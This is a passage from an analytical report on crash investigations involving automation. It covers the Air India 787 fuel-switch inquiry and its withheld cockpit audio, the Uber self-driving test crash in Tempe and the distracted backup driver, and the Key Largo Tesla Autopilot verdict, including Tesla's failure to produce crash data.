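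The charge of bias has some merit, since the bureau chose which fragment of the audio to publish. But it also published facts that were awkward for the airline and the manufacturer. In 2018 the US regulator had warned that the locking feature on some Boeing 737 fuel switches was disengaged. The 787 used a similar design, and Air India had not done the suggested inspections because they were not mandatory. Maintenance staff had replaced the module containing the switches in 2019 and 2023, for reasons unrelated to the switches, and nobody had reported a switch defect since.

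### The competing technical claims

The locking feature is meant to stop a switch from moving by accident. In July 2026 a minister told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in it, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026). The complete thrust control module was still being examined in Seattle, IANS reported in *Air India Crash* (2026). A working lock makes accidental movement less likely, but it does not show who moved the switches or rule out an electrical fault elsewhere.

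The Federation of Indian Pilots argues that such a fault occurred. Chitra, in *FPJ Exclusive*, reports that the federation's simulator tests suggest the switches stayed in "run" during the first seconds of flight, and that engineers see signs of a possible systems or electrical failure. If so, the recorder logged a change although nobody had moved the switches. A simulator can test whether the published timings are consistent, but it reproduces a normal 787 and cannot recreate an unknown fault in this one. The federation also has an interest in clearing the crew. It has to explain why both switch signals changed about a second apart and later changed back, one after the other.

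The government did not exclude these claims entirely. At a July hearing, its lawyer said that investigators had run four simulations a petitioner had asked for, and that the federation could submit material to the bureau (The Pioneer, *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*, 2026). The federation also wanted the bureau to consider findings from an American firm (Jain, *Air India Crash*, 2026).

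A camera facing the controls could probably have shown whether anyone touched the switches. Willie Walsh, then head of the airline trade association IATA, said shortly after the preliminary report that video might well have helped. Pilots' groups have long opposed cockpit cameras, and the treatment of two sentences of cockpit audio probably did not reassure them.

The government had promised the Supreme Court a draft final report, in a sealed envelope, in the first week of October 2026. In mid-November its lawyer said the investigation was nearly finished and asked for another two to three weeks, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The court agreed and postponed the case for two weeks, according to Roy's *Air India crash probe nearing completion*. The bureau had not published a final report by early December 2026,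 almost 18 months after the crash. ICAO asks for one within 12 months if possible, and otherwise for an interim statement.

### Whether protection hides negligence

Critics object that secrecy can protect a careless crew and deny victims evidence. Annex 13 partly addresses this objection. Flight data remain available, signs of gross negligence count in favour of disclosure, and courts can use the facts in a published final report. Some courts admit more than the facts. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2013), an English judge admitted an entire accident report, including the investigators' opinions, as evidence in a lawsuit over a passenger's death.

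The objection is strongest when spoken words are the only evidence on a disputed point, as the Canadian courts thought they were in the Halifax case. An injured passenger may then lose a valid claim because of an unmeasured risk to future investigations.

In India, the same secrecy works against a pilot's family. Yadav's *Air India crash report likely in Oct* reports that when petitioners asked for access to the cockpit recording, the bureau replied that Indian rules impose an "absolute statutory prohibition" on public disclosure. According to The Pioneer, the bureau applies the prohibition to outside committees too. The public has a paraphrase of the recording that invites suspicion of the pilots, and the captain's father cannot check it against the audio.

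The bureau's position is stricter than Annex 13 requires. The annex's absolute ban covers only release to the public, and a court can still consider limited disclosure under the balancing test. The bureau also argues that the law leaves no room for a parallel investigation. But ICAO recommends that states consider a separate inquiry when they want to establish blame or liability, to keep that work away from safety investigators. This recommendation supports a separate inquiry into responsibility more clearly than it supports a second technical investigation, which could interfere with the first.

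Broadcasting the audio would break the promise to every other crew, but courts could let a limited group hear it. ICAO lists closed hearings, protective orders and private review by a judge among the possible safeguards. Under an order like the one in Halifax, experts for the captain's family, the airline and Boeing could hear the recording and challenge the bureau's paraphrase without releasing the audio to anyone else.

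## The Uber crash in Tempe and the camera facing the driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat alone behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Three days later police published video of her looking down in the seconds before the crash. Annex 13 forbids states to publish cockpit video, but no such rule covered video of test drivers. Prosecutors later charged only Vasquez.

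### Two timelines of the same six seconds

The times below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected Herzberg and 39 mph when it hit her.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Vasquez |
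|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; system classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification changes to "other", partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
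| 1.2 | Classification changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; system registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software classified each object and predicted its path from its recent movement and a goal typical of its class. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the movement history. Herzberg was crossing the road for more than five seconds, but the software kept reclassifying her and treating her as a new object. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it generally predicted that she would travel along her lane, and when it could not identify her, it treated her as stationary. It never classified her as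 a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had also restricted emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the system waited one second in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

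The one-second delay probably mattered less than the prediction errors before it. The software limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation with those limits suggests that starting to brake 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to the low or mid 30s mph.

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to use. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* put the alert a second earlier, at the start of the suppression, but the NTSB found that the system gave no alert at that point. The error is unfair to Vasquez because it suggests that she had a warning and failed to act on it in time.

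However, Uber's procedures required her to watch the road rather than wait for alerts, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and 243 feet from the point of impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds. That estimate looks cautious, because at the braking rate police measured, the car needed only about 73 feet to stop. The driver probably had closer to two and a half seconds to start braking.

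### What Vasquez was looking at

The cabin camera recorded the direction of Vasquez's gaze, but what she was looking at was out of view. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads, and the NTSB calculated that she spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the console. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier, on the same section of road.

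Tempe police did their own analysis of the video and counted 204 downward looks in 11.8 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Courthouse News reported that police timed the driver's final look up at half a second before impact, while the NTSB put it at about one second. The difference hardly affects whether she could have stopped, but it shows that timing a glance on video involves some judgment.

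Police also observed that her face sometimes appeared to show "a smirk or laugh" while she looked down, according to Quartz. Her hands were not visible. A smile might suggest that she was watching something entertaining. It also makes an inattentive person look callous, but looking callous has no bearing on whether she could have stopped the car.

Before the drive, the camera filmed Vasquez taking a phone from her backpack and placing it at the bottom of the console. Police used a search warrant to get data from the streaming service Hulu, which showed that her phone was playing the talent show *The Voice* at about the time of the crash, KTAR reported. The NTSB found that her account had been streaming continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip.

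Vasquez told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet. But the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers gave a different account at her plea hearing in 2023, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and she was looking at a messaging program used by Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee.

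Marc Green, a human-factors consultant, accepts the driver's later account. He writes in *Death By Uber 1* that she was only listening to the show and that monitoring the work messages was part of the test protocol. This is possible, since the streaming data cannot show whether she was watching or listening, but the change in her story and Uber's ban on phone use while driving count against it. A log of when she opened messages on the work phone would be a better test than further analysis of her face. If she was reading messages that her managers expected her to monitor, Uber bears more of the responsibility, although she was still looking away from the road.

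### What Uber had decided before the crash

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both tasks to the driver, which allowed the company to run more cars. Vasquez had begun her training in the passenger seat and switched to the single-operator role on 25 October. The NTSB concluded that going from two operators to one increased the demands on the driver and removed a safeguard.

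Green cites reporting by the journalist Lauren Smiley that, a few days before the crash, at least one Uber supervisor had urged the company to bring back the second person because cars with one occupant often returned damaged.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered them incompatible with Uber's system because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

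After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber later resolved the technical conflict by changing its radar frequency, and kept Volvo's braking on during tests.

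Uber could also have discovered Vasquez's behaviour by watching its own footage. It told the NTSB that managers spot-checked cabin videos, but infrequently and usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers found 18 drivers in these checks who had broken the phone rule. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine.

The investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and no colleague had reported her. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

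Removing the second person probably also weakened this supervision. Uber relied mainly on reports to decide whose footage to check, and a colleague in the passenger seat was best placed to see a driver using a phone and report it.

Uber recorded a spot-check only when it revealed an infraction. The company could therefore document drivers' misconduct but not how often managers had looked for it.

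### The order in which the facts came out

Before publishing any video, police called the collision likely unavoidable, and their chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that Herzberg had darted into traffic. On 21 March they posted two clips on Twitter, one of the road and one of Vasquez. *Video of Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident Shows Pedestrian’s Final Moments* (Kopytoff, 2018) pointed out that the road clip cast doubt on Moir's account because it showed Herzberg already in the middle of the road.

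The road clip was misleading in Vasquez's favor. Herzberg becomes visible in the clip only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost impossible to avoid. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggested. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The test overstates what a driver would notice at 44 mph without knowing anyone was there, but Herzberg was clearly visible for much longer than the clip suggests.

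| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| 21 March 2018 | Police clips of the road and of Vasquez |
| May 2018 | NTSB preliminary report: system detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact; emergency braking was off under computer control |
| June 2018 | Police report: 204 downward looks, Hulu data, a conclusion that the crash was avoidable |
| November 2019 | Over 400 pages of NTSB documents, then its findings: repeated misclassification, discarded movement history, one-second suppression, weak supervision of drivers |

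The public therefore knew early on that the system had detected Herzberg and had not braked. *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Urbanism Next's summary of the preliminary report, includes Uber's explanation that it had disabled emergency braking to prevent erratic driving. But the reasons the software failed to predict her path, and most of the evidence about how Uber supervised its drivers, came out 20 months after the video of Vasquez.

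MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) states that headlines blamed Uber at first and shifted to the driver's distraction within days. The article doesn't count the headlines. The timing suggests that the video's release may have contributed to the shift, but news of a distracted test driver would probably have attracted attention without any pictures.

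Green calls the release of the cabin clip highly irresponsible and argues that it was meant to make Vasquez the culprit. There is little evidence of that intent. The police, not Uber, published the clip, along with road footage that contradicted their own chief's account.

A simpler explanation is that anyone can understand a video of a driver looking down, while the system data needed experts to interpret it. Uber prepared a playback of the sensor data at the NTSB's request. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the investigation, but Vasquez was not. This gave Uber a chance, which she did not have, to explain its technology to the investigators, although they did interview her.

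### How the NTSB and the prosecutors assigned responsibility

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

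Like the BEA, the NTSB does not assign legal fault, but it named one person's failure as the probable cause and the company's failures as contributing factors, which looks like a ranking of blame. Green argues that this conclusion contradicts the board's own analysis, where it described people as very poor at monitoring automation and called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency.

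That is a fair criticism of the ranking, but the two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a failure can be predictable and still be the immediate cause of a crash. The board also found that Uber's safety culture had contributed specifically to Vasquez's distraction, though a reader who saw only the probable cause would miss this. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that Uber's managers had become complacent too. He thought they had removed the second person because testing seemed to be going so well.

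Eight months before the NTSB published its findings, prosecutors decided not to prosecute Uber. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She also wrote that the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

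In the letter, Polk thus ended the criminal case against the company and asked for more evidence about its driver. She may have seen unpublished material about Uber before she decided, but she gave no reasons, so nobody outside her office can tell how she weighed the staffing cut or the disabled brakes. Prosecutors still did not charge Uber after the fuller findings came out.

In September 2020 the county announced that a grand jury had indicted Vasquez on one count of negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty and had to wear an ankle monitor while awaiting trial, according to Fronteras Desk's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, after which the court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour.

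Because Vasquez pleaded to endangerment instead of negligent homicide, her plea left open whether her inattention or Uber's decisions legally caused Herzberg's death. In Arizona, negligent homicide requires proof that the defendant caused a death through criminal negligence, a gross failure to perceive a serious risk. Endangerment requires proof that the defendant recklessly exposed someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, but not that the defendant caused a death. Vasquez did admit recklessness, which a just culture policy would not excuse. But defendants accept plea bargains partly to avoid a worse outcome at trial, so the plea is limited evidence of what she was thinking that night.

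According to NHPR's report on the hearing, Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, said that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and that a crash was only a matter of time. He asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). The settlement resolved the family's case faster than a civil trial would have, but it also meant that no jury in that case decided how to divide responsibility between the driver and her employer.

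### How far the job explains the lapse

The police concluded that the crash would not have occurred if Vasquez had been watching the road. They were probably right, but changes to the car might also have prevented it. Simulations by Volvo suggest that Volvo's own braking system would probably have done so. In a simulation by Uber, the company's September 2018 software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The police's conclusion therefore does not settle how much of the blame belongs to Vasquez.

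The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly. Vasquez, however, was looking elsewhere, although she had a clear view of Herzberg for several seconds. The article's point would be a strong defence if she had been watching the road and relying on the car to warn her. Green makes a better objection, that police judged her by data on ordinary drivers, although people supervising automation tend to react more slowly. A slower reaction would use up some, perhaps all, of the two and a half seconds she had after the bend.

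Even so, complacency does not explain everything she did. Monotony can make an overseer's attention drift, but even on her lawyers' account, Vasquez started the television show before the trip. Uber had told her not to use a phone while driving, and the NTSB called her 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction. She had little control over the design of the job, but she could have watched the road and braked, so she does not fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone very well.

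The case against Uber rests mainly on what it already knew. It had caught 18 other drivers breaking the phone rule, so it could have predicted from its own experience that some drivers would get distracted. It also used motorised dummies to train drivers to look out for jaywalkers, while testing software that did not account for them. In effect, Uber relied on its drivers to compensate for a known weakness in the software, but left each of them alone in the car with little supervision.

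It is harder to judge how unusual Vasquez was. The 18 drivers are a minimum, because Uber rarely checked, and its Tempe centre alone employed 254. A fair substitution test would need a sample of cabin footage from other drivers on the same route, to see whether they also looked down for about a third of the drive.

The evidence supports blaming both Vasquez and Uber, although only she faced a criminal charge. Missing information does not fully explain why so much of the blame fell on her. The NTSB had far more evidence than the public did in 2018, and it still named her failure as the probable cause.

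The cabin camera also produced evidence against Uber. The NTSB could fault the company for ignoring its drivers' behaviour partly because the company had been filming them. Without cameras, Uber could have argued more plausibly that it had no way of knowing how they behaved.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. Such a system would probably have reacted when Vasquez looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds, more than 23 minutes before the crash.

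## The Tesla crash in Key Largo and the data the maker held

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with his Tesla's Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. McGee admitted almost immediately that he had not been looking at the road. A federal jury still held Tesla partly responsible in 2025, after the victims' experts recovered crash data that Tesla had told them it did not have.

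### The last minute on Card Sound Road

Autopilot on McGee's 2019 Model S steered the car within its lane and used cruise control to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. It was a driver-assistance system, so McGee still had to watch the road. Off highways, the cruise control could not exceed 45 mph. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode that limit but left the automatic steering on.

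Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the agreed and disputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The table combines these facts with each side's claims. Times calculated from distances assume a steady 62 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | Screen warns that cruise control will not brake while McGee presses the accelerator | Agreed |
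| 20 to 0 | Car detects his hands on the wheel | Tesla's account |
| At least 11 | Intersection is in clear view, 1,000 feet ahead | Agreed |
| About 4 | Radar detects the Tahoe, more than 350 feet ahead | Plaintiffs' account |
| 1.65 | Autopilot aborts and shows a visual alert | Agreed |

The car also detected a stop sign, the line on the road, the road's edge and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible alert about any of them and did not brake. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. Bloom's order lists only the two visual warnings in the table for the final 66 seconds. Both accounts can be right only if the other three warnings came before that, too early to alert McGee to the intersection.

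McGee's testimony helped both sides. He knew the car would not stop for stop signs and that driving safely was his job, but he expected it to stop for a parked car. Tesla argued that he was the sole cause of the crash, but Bloom left that question to a jury, partly because of this expectation, as Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*.

### Where the crash data went

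After a serious crash, a Tesla of this kind combines its video, sensor readings and control data into one file, called a snapshot, and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the file to make an "augmented video" that shows what the car detected and did. The company, which may also be the defendant in a lawsuit over the crash, designs the recorder, receives the recording and owns the tools for reading it.

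The timeline below draws on Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) and, for the events of 2019, on trial testimony quoted in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2019 | Within about three minutes, the car sends the snapshot to Tesla and unlinks its own copy |
| 23 May 2019 | A police investigator asks Tesla for data and receives call logs and the owner's manual, but no snapshot |
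| 19 June 2019 | He takes the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician tells him the data is corrupted |
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs request the crash data; Tesla finds camera video and diagnostic logs but reports no snapshot |
| March and May 2024 | The plaintiffs press for more at two hearings; at the second, Tesla maintains that it has nothing further |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs obtain the computers from the police |
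| After 30 October 2024 | Their experts recover the whole snapshot and find that the car had sent it to Tesla |
| 14 April 2025 | Bloom orders Tesla to pay the costs of the dispute |

The experts could recover the data because unlinking a file generally removes only its entry in the computer's index. The contents stay in memory until something overwrites them. The experts made a bit-by-bit copy of the memory and found the data, along with the file's name and its path on Tesla's server. Alan Moore, the accident reconstruction engineer who testified about this for the plaintiffs, called the data "a treasure-trove of how this crash happened".

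The police investigator, Corporal Riso, testified that when he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, the lawyer said a letter would do and dictated what to put in it. The technician swore that he had powered up only one of the two computers, the one behind the touchscreen. Moore's analysis indicated that someone had also powered up the Autopilot computer that day, and that its data was accessible.

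### Negligence or concealment

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot, trying to delete it and steering the police away from it. They asked Bloom either to enter judgment for them or to treat the defect as proven.

Tesla admitted that it had held the snapshot all along but called this an honest mistake. Its system normally indexes each snapshot under an identifier for the car's computer and another for the trip. Staff had searched for both identifiers and found neither, so they concluded the car had never sent the file.

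Bloom mostly accepted this. She found that Tesla could have searched more carefully and called the failure negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had "willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence". She also found that the plaintiffs had enough time to use the data, since the trial was still three months away.

The word "lied" in Electrek's headline therefore goes further than the judge did. Electrek also wrote in a later article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025. That appears to be a mix-up, since Electrek's earlier report attributes the October order to a different judge, Michael Robinson, in a separate wrongful-death suit.

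The missing index entries plausibly explain why the search failed in 2023. They explain less about 2019, when a Tesla lawyer reportedly told the investigator what to request. Bloom knew of the accusation about the police when she ruled, but the jury later heard Riso give his account in person. The plaintiffs' lawyer also told the court that Tesla had used the snapshot for its own analysis of the crash, which would mean that someone at Tesla had been able to find it.

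The police investigated with a one-sided set of records. The call logs were evidence about McGee's phone use and the owner's manual was evidence that Tesla had warned him, so both pointed towards him. The snapshot was the best record of what the car had detected and done, but for more than five years nobody outside Tesla could read it. The effect fits the pattern of selective release, though the judge's finding counts against calling it deliberate.

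The case also shows how easily the data stored in the car, the alternative to the maker's copy, can be lost. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer and emeritus faculty member at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a small memory card behind the dashboard that can hold data going back to the day of purchase. Extracting the data is "super painful" because the format is proprietary. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who also runs a crash-data company, warns that an insurer may write off the car and sell it for parts before anyone checks it for data. In some of his cases, the parts ended up all over North America. In Key Largo, the police had removed the computers and kept them, which is probably why any data could be recovered.

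### What the recovered data showed

The data showed that the car had detected the obstacles ahead. Tesla says the detections came from "shadow mode", software that runs in the background to gather data for future features and cannot brake or steer. The Tahoe was off the road and side-on, and Tesla says its emergency braking in 2019 was designed only for the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, because braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms.

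A warning would have required less of the car than automatic braking. Hard braking from 62 mph takes roughly 180 feet on a dry road, so if the radar detected the Tahoe at 350 feet, an immediate alarm would have given McGee a little under two seconds to start braking and still stop in time. With his head down, he might have needed longer, but any braking would have softened the impact. Moore believed the car should have warned McGee or braked, although he conceded that he had never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have triggered.

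The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road is a two-lane rural road with curves, almost no lighting and frequent pedestrians, yet the car let McGee use Autopilot there. Moore testified that the map data in the car's computer marked the area as a restricted zone for automatic steering. Autopilot did not switch itself off or warn McGee about the restriction.

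After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. According to Tesla, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, rejected that recommendation five years before the verdict. Tesla also argues that only one of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019 restricted use by location (geofencing). That model was a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving. Tesla's system followed lane markings rather than maps, and the company wanted drivers to decide where to use it.

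The argument about industry practice is fairly strong, but the one about maps is weaker. The car already applied a 45 mph limit because it was not on a highway, so it could tell types of road apart. Tesla chose to use that information to limit speed but not to block automatic steering.

The Tesla monitored McGee's attention by checking whether his hands were on the wheel, whereas the test car in Tempe had filmed where its driver was looking. A driver who ignored enough warnings got a "strikeout", which locked him out of Autopilot. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings.

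These logs are damaging to McGee because they show that he had ignored warnings for months. They also show that the safeguard did not work on him and that Tesla was collecting the evidence. The company did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system. No employee could have reviewed every driver's log, but software could have counted the strikeouts and suspended his use of Autopilot. Mary Cummings, another expert for the plaintiffs, thought the changes in Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall would probably have done so.

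The two sides disagree about whether McGee's hands were on the wheel in the last seconds. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the snapshot showed they were off it. Tesla says the car detected his hands on the wheel continuously for at least 20 seconds, and that he kept one hand there while he searched for the phone with the other. Tesla presents this as proof that McGee was in control. If Tesla is right, however, the car registered McGee as engaged while he was looking at the floor, which is the plaintiffs' complaint about the design. A log of hands on the wheel is therefore poor evidence that an overseer was paying attention.

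A camera might have detected that McGee's eyes were off the road. Tesla responds that only four cars on the market in 2019 monitored drivers that way and that nobody can show it would have made him look up. Cummings accepted that she could not know whether McGee would have been using his phone without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without any automation. The plaintiffs argued that months of using Autopilot had made McGee complacent, but the warnings he ignored over those months could equally mean that he was careless to begin with. One could test this by comparing how often he looked away with Autopilot on and off, but a steering wheel sensor does not record where a driver looks.

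### Why Tesla owed a third of one sum and all of another

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages. The breakdown below is based on figures from Tesla's motion, Electrek's report on the appeal and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

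| | Total | Tesla's part | McGee's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation, Benavides's estate | about $59m | $19.5m | about $39.5m |
| Compensation, Angulo | $70m | $23.1m | $46.9m |
| Punitive damages | $200m | $200m | none |
| All | about $329m | about $243m | about $86m |

Compensatory damages pay for a loss, and Tesla and McGee both caused this one, so each was responsible only for its own share. McGee was not a defendant and had already settled with the victims, so his column shows his share of the fault, not what he paid. The jury's percentages did not reduce the punitive damages, because those punish a defendant for its own conduct. Tesla therefore owed nearly three-quarters of the total, although it had a third of the fault. Some coverage, such as the summary on Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* page, gives the verdict as $329 million because it includes McGee's share.

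The plaintiffs had been willing to settle for $60 million, and Tesla had refused, according to Fortune (2025).

It also mattered that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most American states, a driver who is 67 percent at fault collects nothing. If McGee had been injured instead, Tesla would probably have owed him no compensation in those states, even with the same evidence and the same percentages.

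### Whether the missing data drove the verdict

Cummings told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of "Tesla's cover up of a lot of the data". Tesla quotes her in its motion, where it asks for a new trial on the ground that this evidence inflamed the jurors. Tesla says Bloom ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but only after the jury had heard about it at length. Bloom then let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective.

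Three days after the verdict, Koopman and Nelson pointed to weak driver monitoring, the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and Tesla's aggressive marketing as reasons for the large award. They did not suggest that the missing data had caused it. Neither had worked on the case, and Koopman called his view a "hot take" because he had not yet seen the trial transcripts. The Marquette article similarly explains the verdict as agreement with the plaintiffs' arguments about roads and monitoring, though it mentions the deletion claims in connection with punitive damages.

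Their reading of the 33 percent is persuasive. The plaintiffs could have made much of their case without the snapshot, since the manual's restrictions and the shape of the road were already known. The recovered data made that case more concrete by adding the map flag and a fuller record of the car's alerts. Jurors who wanted to punish a cover-up might also have assigned Tesla more than a third of the fault. The $200 million is harder to explain, because the jury gave no reasons and had heard about the data from several witnesses.

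We also cannot tell how far the fuller record shifted blame away from McGee. The jury saw all of it and still assigned him two-thirds of the blame, but no comparable jury decided the case without the snapshot.

### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July and afterward listed the case as pending.

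Under Florida law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the danger. Under either test, the jury must judge the car by what was technically possible when the company made it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs failed both tests because no car in 2019 could have prevented this crash. That answers the claim about automatic braking well, but it is less convincing on roads and driver monitoring, where the plaintiffs argued that a different design might have kept McGee from relying on Autopilot on that road.

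The punitive award looks more vulnerable. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that a company cannot be guilty of either if it followed industry standards and warned its drivers. The foundation relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash.

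Even if the court doesn't overturn the award, it could reduce it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want any punitive damages capped at three times the compensation that Tesla itself owes, which would lower the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The foundation argues that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio, which would lower it to about $85 million. If the state cap were instead based on the full $129 million in compensation, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

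Between the verdict and February 2026, Tesla settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits, according to Electrek. In September it settled another, over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck and the car's driver died, as 凤凰网 reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential. Much of what the public knows about the Key Largo snapshot comes from trial testimony, and a case that settles before trial produces none.

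## A Waymo remote assistant's one-word answer

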